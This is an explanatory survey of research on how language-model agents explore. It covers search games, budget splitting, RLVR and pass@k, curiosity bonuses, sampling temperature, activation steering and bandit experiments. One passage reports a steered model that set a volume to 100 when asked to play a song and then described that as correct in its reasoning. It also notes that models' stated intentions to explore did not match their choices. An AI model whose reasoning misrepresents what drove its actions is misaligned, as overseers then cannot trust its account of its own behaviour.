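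JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models against a few lines of code for each game. The HillSearch code spends 80% of its queries on random points spread evenly over the interval and the rest near the best point so far. The TreeSearch code picks the next node by softmax, favouring nodes whose parent had a high reward. The MaxSatSearch code tries random settings for half the game, then flips one switch at a time in the best setting so far. With 36 queries, its 18 random settings have a 69% chance of meeting the gold condition at least once.

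| Player, with 36 queries | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple code | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

None of the simple programs measures uncertainty, and the one for TreeSearch uses the same softmax that fails the test for directed exploration. They win because they try different things for longer. In the failed games that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5-7B tried about six scattered points in HillSearch and then stayed near a decoy. In TreeSearch it entered a branch and followed it to the end, and in MaxSatSearch it changed only a few switches at a time.

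The comparison somewhat favours the code, because the people who wrote it also designed the traps. The scores also vary between versions of a game. On a second HillSearch curve, GPT-5 scored 0.41 against 0.88 for the code, but in another MaxSatSearch game it scored 0.83 against 0.74. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores are a poor guide to what stronger models can do. However, more reasoning did not help GPT-5 mini.

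### Splitting the budget

JafariRaviz and colleagues then divided the same budget among several independent runs and kept the best result. In principle, this cannot beat the best possible single run. If four runs make 12 queries each, a single player with 48 queries could make all the same queries and find the same best value. This also holds in TreeSearch, because the explored regions all connect through the root and one player could visit them in turn. A single player can also use early results to choose later queries, while separate runs cannot use each other's results.

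The models usually did better when their query budget was split across several runs. In TreeSearch with 48 queries, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 with one run to 0.94 with four, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.71 to 0.96. In HillSearch, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.33 to 0.74 with three runs. The gains were smaller and less consistent where a model already did well. GPT-5's MaxSatSearch score rose from 0.78 to 0.82 with two runs but fell to 0.76 with four.

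In TreeSearch, a player that entered one of the six branches at random and walked straight ahead would score almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B. Half the time it would reach 45, and otherwise it would end at about 16, for an average score of 0.68. With four runs of 12 queries, at least one run would enter a good branch 94% of the time, and the average score would be 0.95. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71 and 0.96. In this game, randomness in the first choice of branch was enough to make repeated runs effective, even though the model made little use of what it saw afterwards.

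The runs also have to be long enough. When 36 queries are split into four runs, each run has nine queries and can reach a value of at most 33, for a score of 0.73. GPT-5 scored 0.65 with four such runs but 0.93 with three runs of 12 queries.

Splitting a budget into several short runs helps when a longer run brings little extra success. Suppose a run with a quarter of the budget succeeds 10% of the time and a full run 20% of the time. At least one of four independent short runs then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the two rates were 50% and 100%, the four short runs would succeed only 94% of the time. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that when the success rate grows as a power of the budget with an exponent below one, splitting helps up to some budget and not beyond it.

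The improvement therefore measures how badly the agents used their information in single runs. An agent can in theory use a record of past attempts to find what it has not tried, but these agents did better when they periodically lost the record and started again.

Starting again also discards useful discoveries, so JafariRaviz and colleagues tried replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals. With 48 queries and the best number of summaries for each game, Qwen2.5-7B's scores rose from 0.33 to 0.62 in HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 in TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 in MaxSatSearch. The summaries contained no new observations, but in HillSearch, for example, they listed the largest unexplored gaps and prompted the model to consider whether it was stuck near a local maximum. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the shorter prompt and how much from pointing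 out what the model had not examined.

### Sampling while the model is still learning

Repeated sampling has a larger role in training, where successful attempts can change the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right ones more likely. Yang and colleagues point out that all the variety in the answers comes from the model's token distribution.

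A common algorithm, GRPO, compares answers within a group. Each answer's reward r becomes an "advantage":

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes, training on that problem stalls. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance of producing at least one right answer in a group of eight.

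More variety in wording does not necessarily solve this. In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers to a problem often cluster on one strategy, even when the model can use others. Their method prompts the model with particular strategies, treats each combination of problem and prompt as a bandit arm, and uses a Bayesian rule to choose the combinations where further attempts are most likely to be informative. This improved training for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The model still samples the wording of each answer at random, but the method uses earlier results to choose what to attempt.

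RLVR also tends to reduce the variety it relies on. Training most often reinforces the right answers that the model already samples most, which makes them more common still. The token distribution narrows as a result, an effect researchers call entropy collapse.

#### Does training reach anything new?

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR, and argue that it mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve with enough attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 difficult mathematics problems that were not in the training set.

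| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the untrained base model solves more problems when each gets 256. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, a different trained version of the model solved 19 problems with repeated sampling, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to check for lucky guesses, and found at least one sound derivation for most of the problems.

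Lower entropy explains only part of the decline. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature does not specifically restore the correct solutions that training made rarer.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute the conclusion. If one in eight answers to a problem is right, each attempt has about a 1/8 chance of success, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, continuing from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while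 pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some problems can also become solvable while the total number solved falls. Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that some with no success in 256 attempts became solvable early in training, although more went from solvable to unsolved. When they trained only on problems where all eight answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They scored wrong answers −1 instead of 0, so training could make those answers less likely even when the model had produced no correct one.

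A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Some of the "new" solutions may therefore have been rare ones that training made common. A softmax gives any text a nonzero probability, so whether training goes "beyond" the base model depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets.

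The dispute continued through 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that RLVR lets a model solve essentially no new problems. The totals alone do not justify that conclusion, for the reason Chen and colleagues give. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) counted gains and losses separately and found that the model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's output probabilities but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. But *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that curriculum training can go beyond the base model.

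The evidence supports a modest version of Yue and colleagues' claim. Ordinary RLVR mainly raises the probability of solutions the base model can already produce. The trained model also solves some problems that the base model fails in hundreds of attempts, but it usually stops solving some that the base model could solve.

### Paying a model for surprising answers

One way to keep answers varied is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. The bonus is larger when the model's token distribution is more spread out. It is the same whichever token the sampler draws, so it does not distinguish an unusual answer from a common one.

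Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, whose title stands for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, instead reward answers that are improbable under the model's own distribution. For an answer of T tokens, the surprise is

B = −(1/T) × Σ ln(probability of each token)

which is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × B)

where α scales the surprise, κ caps the bonus at a fraction of the original reward, and ω sets its weight. Suppose ω and α are 1 and κ is 2. A right answer with r = 1 earns 1.2 if its surprise is 0.2 and 1.5 if its surprise is 0.8. A wrong answer with r = −1 earns −0.8 and −0.5 in the same cases. Training therefore favours unusual right answers and penalises confident mistakes most, while the cap stops the model from profiting by writing wrong but strange text.

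With this bonus, Qwen3-4B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 50.6%, and its pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The bonus worked best when it was strong early in training and then dropped sharply. Keeping its weight constant gave no average improvement.

The bonus measures how unusual the text is by the model's own predictions. As Amayuelas and colleagues object, this is not the same as ignorance about an environment. Dai and colleagues' second bonus comes closer to measuring ignorance. They train several predictors of the final reward on different samples of past answers and give a larger bonus where the predictions disagree more. The disagreement fell during training and was lower on the training problems than on unfamiliar ones, as a measure of ignorance should be. With 16 predictors, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6% under PPO, another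 training algorithm. Both bonuses improved results by similar amounts, so the scores alone do not show that measuring ignorance worked better than rewarding unusual text.

Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, also use surprise, but to redistribute credit among the answers to a problem while keeping the total roughly constant. Ordinary GRPO gives two equally correct answers the same credit, so a common solution receives more total credit because the model writes it more often. With their method, models solved a wider range of problems and kept that advantage when given many attempts.

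### Varied ideas in research agents

An agent that builds software over many hours may benefit more from varied plans than from varied wording. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, which consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. They measured diversity as the entropy of the model types that the agent planned to train, using up to five initial ideas per run. Agents with more varied plans won medals more often. However, the stronger group of language models proposed 3.5 model types on average, compared with 2.8 for the weaker group, so the correlation could simply reflect that stronger language models have more ideas.

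They therefore ran an experiment with one language model, DeepSeek-R1, on 22 of the tasks. The normal agents saw descriptions of their earlier ideas and had instructions to try different approaches at different levels of complexity. The altered agents had instructions to propose similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with another.

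About half of that drop came from two tasks on converting written text to its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use the same model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried methods they could get to work. Variety thus made up for some of the agents' limitations as programmers. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as agents write better code, and suggest that variety may then matter more for searching among good ideas.

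With the other sources of diversity removed, raising or lowering the temperature from the recommended 0.6 made no difference to the medal rate or to most other measures. Only a ranking based on head-to-head comparisons improved at higher temperatures. Audran-Reiss and colleagues suspect that temperature also affected how well the agent carried out its plans. The variety that clearly helped came from instructions and a record of earlier ideas. An agent that uses such a record to look for something different is no longer making independent draws.

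Widening the range of ideas helps only if the agent can still carry some of them out. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) found that the idea-generating stages of automated research systems produced the most feasible proposals it measured, but in one case these were also the least original.

### Finding a solution without learning the environment

Repeated attempts can succeed without the agent learning anything about its environment. For example, someone entering random codes on a lock with a four-digit code needs 10,000 tries on average, while someone who never repeats a code needs about 5,000. If the lock also shows how many digits are correct, a person who changes one digit at a time can open it within 37 tries. The random guesser still needs 10,000 on average because they don't use this information to choose the next code. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with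 RLVR* (2026) makes a similar point about training, that drawing more answers does not change the distribution they come from. Its method alters the model's internal activations to produce different distributions.

Defenders of repeated sampling can answer that many tasks do not require the agent to know its environment. A good test suite already specifies what a correct program does, so the agent only has to write one that passes. Selection can also turn random variation into lasting improvement if the successes are kept. RLVR keeps them by updating the model's weights, and a research agent can start its next version from the best one so far. This is a good argument for an engineer who can easily run many attempts and has a reliable test.

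The case for varied attempts is weaker where failures have consequences. Pass@256 counts one success and 255 failures as a success, whereas regret includes the loss from every failure. Pass@256 suits a programmer who can discard 255 broken versions of a program, but not a doctor choosing treatments at random for 256 patients, because every patient's result matters. Every result also matters for an agent that sends emails, spends money or changes a live database, unless it can first practise on a copy.

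## Whether token randomness changes the agent's actions

Repeated attempts help only if the agent acts differently across them, and raising the temperature is the usual way to make that happen. This works only if the extra randomness in the tokens changes which actions the agent chooses. That is easy to check in bandit problems, because the agent has few possible actions and researchers can count them.

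### Early commitment with two buttons

In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare had Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, play a game with two buttons. Each press gave a random number of points with a standard deviation of 10. The buttons averaged 95 and 105 points in the easiest version, 99 and 101 in a harder one, and 100 each in a third. The researchers instructed the agent to explore until it was fully confident which button was better, and it wrote a short thought before every press. They ran each version 65 times, with 50 rounds per run.

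In all three versions, the agent usually settled on one button after a few presses. With averages of 95 and 105, this is defensible because the better button is ahead 89% of the time after three presses of each. With averages of 99 and 101, the better button is ahead only 60% of the time after three presses of each, and 76% after 25. Mixtral often committed to the wrong button in this version. When the buttons are equal, committing to one does not lower the average reward, but the agent's confidence has no basis in the results. In one such run, the agent kept writing that it would check the other button occasionally, but it never did.

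In the version with equal buttons, Rahn and colleagues then raised the temperature until the model's text no longer contained a readable choice. Up to that point, the agent committed to one button much as it had before the increase.

For example, suppose the model is about to name a button. With invented numbers, the logit for Button 1 is 7 higher than the logit for Button 2, and 20 higher than the logit for each of 50,000 tokens that would make no sense there.

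| Temperature | Button 1 | Button 2 | A senseless token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 91.7% | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 30.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% |

Each senseless token is very unlikely, but there are so many that most of the probability lost by Button 1 goes to them. Even if software removed them before sampling, Button 2 would have only a 3% chance of being chosen at temperature 2.

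### How a decision forms

Rahn and colleagues sampled continuations after each token of a thought, which shows when the agent's choice was settled. In round 4 of their example, the share of continuations ending in Button 1 changed as the thought went on, so individual tokens helped determine the choice. By round 17, the wording of the thought no longer affected the choice.

Random draws can decide which of two buttons an agent settles on without making it try both. Half the runs might settle on each button, so the results vary across runs even though each run neglects one button. That variation helps best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of several runs, but an agent that has to learn within one run needs to try both buttons during that run.

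Newer models that reason at length may stay undecided for longer. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a text-based maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. When the model also stated its decision in words, it usually did so hundreds of tokens later.

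Tokens sampled during a long stretch of reasoning could therefore influence the agent's move. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice followed the transplanted text. In *ReflAct*, replacing the agent's written thought in a household task changed the probabilities of its next actions. Neither experiment shows how many changes in a model's preference come from random sampling, since the preference can also change as the model reasons at temperature zero.

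Some decisions are largely settled before the reasoning starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) of two reasoning models. Before the first reasoning token, the classifier could already predict well whether the model would call a tool. This early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

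### Steering the agent's indecision

Since temperature had so little effect, Rahn and colleagues tried changing the activations instead. Their method, entropic activation steering, looks for a pattern of activations that goes with an undecided agent:

1. Run the game with equal buttons 65 times and save the prompt from each of the 50 rounds, for a total of 3,250 prompts.
2. For each prompt, record the activations z at its last token in layer 16 of the network. Sample 25 responses to the same prompt and compute the entropy h of the choices in them.
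3. Subtract the average activations of the run from each z, to remove what is particular to that run's history.
4. Average the differences, giving more weight to the prompts with higher entropy.

The result is the steering vector:

u = Σ h × (z − run average) / Σ h

Suppose a run has two rounds with entropies of 0.6 and 0.1, and one of the numbers in z is 3 in the first round and 1 in the second. Its average is 2, so the differences from the average are +1 and −1. Weighting them by entropy gives u = (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 0.71. The number in z tends to be higher when the agent is undecided, so adding u raises it. If both rounds had the same entropy, the differences would cancel out and u would be 0.

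When the agent plays a new game, software adds β × u to the layer-16 activations at every token the model generates. Rahn and colleagues usually set β to 2. The weights and the sampling temperature stay the same.

Steering raised the entropy of the agent's choices far more than temperature did, and the agent no longer committed so early. The agent's thoughts also changed. After a good result from Button 2, the ordinary agent wrote that the result justified its confidence and pressed Button 2 again. Given the same prompt, the steered agent noted that both buttons were variable and tried Button 1 once more. The ordinary agent typically used words such as "superior" and "reinforces" in its thoughts, while the steered agent used words such as "volatility" and "uncertainty".

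A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so disturbing the network was not enough to cause the change. A vector computed from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and the method worked on a second model, DBRX.

Rahn and colleagues conclude that language models explicitly represent uncertainty about their actions. The controls support this, but being undecided about what to do is different from being ignorant of the environment. A player who knows that two buttons give the same reward has no reason to prefer either, but has nothing left to learn about them. Another possible confound is that entropy fell during each run, so the vector may partly encode being early in the game. Comparing prompts in which an arm has the same average reward after 2 pulls and after 200 would help separate these explanations.

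Steering at a fixed strength also makes the agent's choices more varied whether or not the agent has anything left to learn. An agent that had pressed both buttons a thousand times would still be steered towards indecision just as strongly. The extra variation would count as epistemic exploration only if the steering strength depended on the agent's ignorance, or if the network responded to the vector differently as the record grew.

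The change in the agent's thoughts is weak evidence that it is seeking information. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found no correlation between reasoning models' stated intentions to explore and how novel or rare their subsequent choices were. A model's written reasoning can also adapt to a decision imposed on it. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models towards calling a tool, one model was asked to play a song but had only a volume control. It set the volume to 100 and described this as the correct action in its reasoning.

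Later research has addressed when to steer. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) reran agents from every step of their tasks with four kinds of steering. Measures of uncertainty identified runs that were likely to fail, but no single measure reliably identified the step at which steering would help. In all 12 settings, a system that learned from the measured effects of steering did better than leaving the agent alone. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) treats choosing a steering policy as an online learning problem, so that a coding agent's results can guide the next choice.

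### One-letter answers

If an agent writes no thought before choosing, temperature acts directly on its choice. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested this with DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. In each trial, the model saw a list of its earlier visits and chose whether to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. It could answer with only one token. In one version, each planet had gold on 25% of visits. In the other, X had gold on 75% of visits and Y on 25%. Each model played both versions at four sampling settings, with 200 runs of 100 trials for each combination.

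The settings combined temperature with top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. Two settings used a top-p of 0.5, with temperatures of 0 and 1, and two used a top-p of 1, with temperatures of 1 and 2. When there are only two plausible answers, the leading one almost always has at least half the probability, so a top-p of 0.5 removes the other. In practice, only the settings with a top-p of 1 let chance affect the choice.

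With equal planets and temperature 0, DeepSeek chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of runs, Gemini-2.5 in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. At temperature 2, Gemini-2.5 visited each planet 50% of the time on average, but its share of visits to planet X varied between runs with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. The standard deviation would be 5 points if a fair coin decided each visit, and it was 18 points for people in an earlier experiment.

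With unequal planets, all three models earned between 72 and 75 rewards at their best settings, close to the 75 expected from a player who knew which planet was better. These scores are poor evidence of learning because the models almost always visited X first, and X was the better planet. An agent that started with X and never switched would also average 75.

Gemini-2.5 changed most as the temperature rose:

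| Gemini-2.5 with unequal planets | Temperature 0 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards per 100 trials | 74.2 | 50.1 |
| Visits to the better planet | 98% | 65% |
| Switched after finding nothing | 1% | 51% |
| Rewards expected from its choices | 74.0 | 57.5 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop of 24 rewards to invalid answers, which made up about 2% of the total and earned nothing. But two invalid answers per hundred trials can lower rewards by at most about 1.5 on average. The fall in visits to the better planet explains much more of the drop. Visiting that planet 65% of the time should earn 0.65 × 75 + 0.35 × 25 = 57.5 rewards, a drop of about 16.5. Together, the two effects leave around 6 rewards unexplained. Invalid answers could make up the difference only if at least 13% of answers were invalid.

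Gemini-2.5's frequent switching at temperature 2 does not show that it was responding to results. It switched after 51% of failures and 32% of successes. A player who ignored results and chose at random, picking the better planet 65% of the time, would switch after 54% of failures and 40% of successes. These rates differ because failures are more common on the planet the player visits less, and a random choice made after visiting that planet is more likely to be a switch. Most of the difference between Gemini-2.5's two rates would therefore appear without any learning.

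Wang and colleagues also fitted a standard learning model to the choices. After each visit, the value V of the chosen planet moves towards the result r, which is 1 for gold and 0 for nothing:

V ← V + A × (r − V)

P(choose Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D × (V_Y − V_X)))

The fitted learning rates (A) were 0.09 to 0.22 with equal planets and 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. Choice determinism (D), the inverse of a bandit softmax's temperature, was almost exactly 5 in nearly every case, but fell to 0.93 for Gemini-2.5 at a sampling temperature of 2 with unequal planets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, and that this strategy mostly persists when the sampling settings change.

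However, the fit capped D at 5, so the true figure may be higher. The learning model also cannot fully explain the rigidity. Both values start at zero, so if the first visit finds nothing, they are still equal and the formula gives a 50% chance of switching. But with equal planets at temperature 0, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3% of failures. A tendency to repeat the previous choice would explain this better, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding one to future versions of the model.

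The one-token limit kept the models from comparing the planets' records in writing before choosing, so these results do not show how they would play if they could.

### When a higher temperature helps

Raising the temperature can make an agent try more actions when the action is short and the alternatives are not too improbable. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tested Llama-3.1 8B at several temperatures in a bandit and in TextWorld, a set of text-based cooking games. One of the bandit's five arms gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. The model played 20 runs of 500 rounds at each temperature. Here, a suffix failure is a run in which the model never chose the best arm in the second half.

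| Temperature | Bandit: suffix failures | Bandit: regret | TextWorld: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90.0 | 39.4% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 90.0 | 30.7% |
| 1 | 85% | 86.9 | 14.3% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 34.6 | 0.0% |

At temperatures up to 1, the model had more regret than picking arms at random, which would give 80. At a temperature of 1.5, it chose the best arm 68% of the time and had less regret than epsilon-greedy, which had 45.0. The noise made the model try other arms, and it then favoured the one with the best rewards. Undirected randomness can thus supply information that a model uses well, even though the model did not choose its actions to get that information.

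The best temperature for the bandit task reduced the TextWorld score to zero. An agent in TextWorld has to write valid commands for many steps, and Gurjar and colleagues report that higher temperatures produced more invalid or incoherent ones.

Raising the temperature helped less in a game with short answers but many possible actions. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had models play Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements such as water and fire to create new ones. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the larger models repeated fewer combinations, but most of the new ones failed. Only 3,452 of the game's 259,560 combinations produce anything, so a combination is unlikely to work just because it is new.

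### How one token changes a long run

Temperature often has little effect on a model playing a bandit game, but a single token can change which action an agent with many tools takes. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the sampler draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains it, with each interval as wide as the token's probability. In the refund example, looking up the order has the first 63.7% of the range, so the agent looks up the order if the draw is 0.63 and escalates the case if it is 0.64. Each action returns different information, which enters the prompt and changes the probabilities of all later tokens.

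The random number is unrelated to the customer or the order, so any effect of the agent's ignorance on its choices must come from the model's probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal also warn against imagining that the network tries out random lines of reasoning internally, since only the sampler draws at random. With the same starting seed, inputs and numerical conditions, the agent would repeat the entire run exactly.

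In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how randomness affects coding agents, using 60,000 runs on 500 real software issues. With one model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs on the same issue typically first differed at token 5 when the temperature was 1 and at token 56 when it was 0.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, tried to add the same method to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the issue. Sampling played no part, and the researchers attribute such differences to numerical effects like rounding.

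These results are compatible with the bandit experiments. A bandit player faces the same choice every round, and its record increasingly favours one arm. One unusual pull adds a single line to that record, and the agent can return to its usual arm in the next round. In a coding task, each action changes which files the agent has read or edited, so two runs that diverge may never return to the same state. Small chances also add up over a long task, so if random draws change the action at only 2% of steps, about 64% of 50-step runs will contain at least one changed action.

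In the Django case, rounding differences happened to lead one run to a wider search, which proved useful. These differences did not depend on which parts of the code the agent had yet to understand, so their large effect on the outcome does not make the variation epistemic.

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that, with a simple set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of issues at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature 0. They credit the gain to "stochastic exploration". Devstral-2, a stronger model, showed no such gain, solving 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0. Hydari and Iqbal note that always choosing the most likely token can make a model repeat itself, so DeepSWE-preview may instead have improved because sampling helped it escape loops.

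## Whether agents seek out what they do not know

In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested language models at temperature zero to isolate what they call "deliberate" exploration. Their models date from 2023, and newer ones do far better on some tasks, but later researchers have reused the study's bandit, measures and prompts.

### Five buttons and 32 prompts

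The agent chooses among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button gives a reward 60% of the time and the other four do so 40% of the time. Before every choice, the model reads the rules and the record so far. Krishnamurthy and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the prompt by combining five either-or choices:

- The options are buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The instructions are neutral, or they hint that the agent should balance exploration and exploitation.
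- The record lists every round, or it summarises each option's number of pulls and average reward.
- The model answers at once, or it reasons in writing first.
- The model names one option, or it gives a probability for each and software draws one.

They counted suffix failures, here meaning runs in which the agent never chose the best button in the last 50 rounds. To detect the opposite fault, spreading choices too evenly, they multiplied the least-used button's share of the rounds by five. The result is 1 if the agent presses all the buttons equally often and 0 if it ignores at least one.

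| Player | Suffix failures | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 0 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, giving probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, best prompt, temperature 0 | 0% | 0.33 |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt was no better than the greedy rule at avoiding suffix failures. It pressed its least-used button less than once per 100 rounds on average, so in several runs it never tried at least one of the five buttons. Each GPT-4 figure comes from only ten runs, so the change from 50% to 40% at temperature 1 is a difference of one run.

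The problem did not show in the rewards. Many runs happened to settle on the best button early, and GPT-4's median reward was higher than Thompson sampling's. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the game to 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs had suffix failures, and GPT-4 earned much less than the standard algorithms.

When GPT-4 gave probabilities instead of naming a button, it had no suffix failures but spread its choices almost evenly. In a test of 200 rounds, it never narrowed them down. Thompson sampling would have chosen the weaker buttons less often as evidence built up.

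The only combination that avoided both faults used the buttons, the hint, the summary and written reasoning, with a reminder at the end of the prompt to reason. Over 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3% of 40 runs. When the full list of rounds replaced the summary, 12% of runs had suffix failures.

GPT-4 could therefore explore without random sampling, but it did so reliably only when software gave it a summary containing the averages and pull counts that UCB uses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that such a summary may not be possible in more complex tasks, where an agent may encounter each situation only a few times.

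Some later models also commit early, even when they can see the counts. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents for 50 rounds. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent saw each peer's past performance and how often it had used that peer. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and kept using it, whether or not it was the better one. The UCB algorithm mostly ended up using the better peer.

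A few rounds give far too little evidence to choose between the peers. After three questions each, the better peer is ahead only 44% of the time. Using the worse peer throughout this game loses only five correct answers on average, but an agent that never checks again would keep losing answers in a longer game. In larger experiments with several agents, prompting them to balance exploration and exploitation often worked worse than choosing peers at random.

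Choi and colleagues call the failure "fundamental and structural". The newest model they ran in this test dates from 2025, so the result does not show that later models must fail too. The result extends a pattern that JafariRaviz and colleagues found in their three search games, where models also settled too soon.

### People and models on the same bandits

Suffix failures reveal that an agent neglected the best option, but not how it made its other choices. For *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Ziyuan Zhang and colleagues used a method from psychology. They fitted a formula to each player's choices and read the kind of exploration from the fitted numbers:

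P(arm k) is proportional to exp(β × [Qₖ + φ × Sₖ + ρ × Rₖ])

Qₖ is the estimated reward of arm k, and Sₖ is the standard deviation of that estimate, a measure of its uncertainty. Rₖ is 1 if the player chose arm k in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A low β means the choices are more random. A positive φ means the player favours uncertain arms, which is directed exploration. A positive ρ means the player tends to repeat the last choice.

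In one of the tasks, the typical values for people were about 0.17 for β, 0.9 for φ and 5.4 for ρ. Suppose a player with these values has just chosen arm A, which has an estimate of 60 points and an uncertainty of 2. The only other arm, B, has an estimate of 58 and an uncertainty of 8. The formula gives a 42% chance that the player chooses B next. That chance would be 22% if φ were zero and 15% if φ were −0.5.

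The simpler task had two arms with fixed averages and lasted ten rounds. Forty-five people had played it 20 times each. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 chose more randomly than people and did less directed exploration. Asking the models to reason in writing made their choices less random and more directed, and DeepSeek-V3 then exceeded the human level of directed exploration. Allowing more thinking made one reasoning model, o3-mini, less random and more directed than people, but moved another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, towards the human values.

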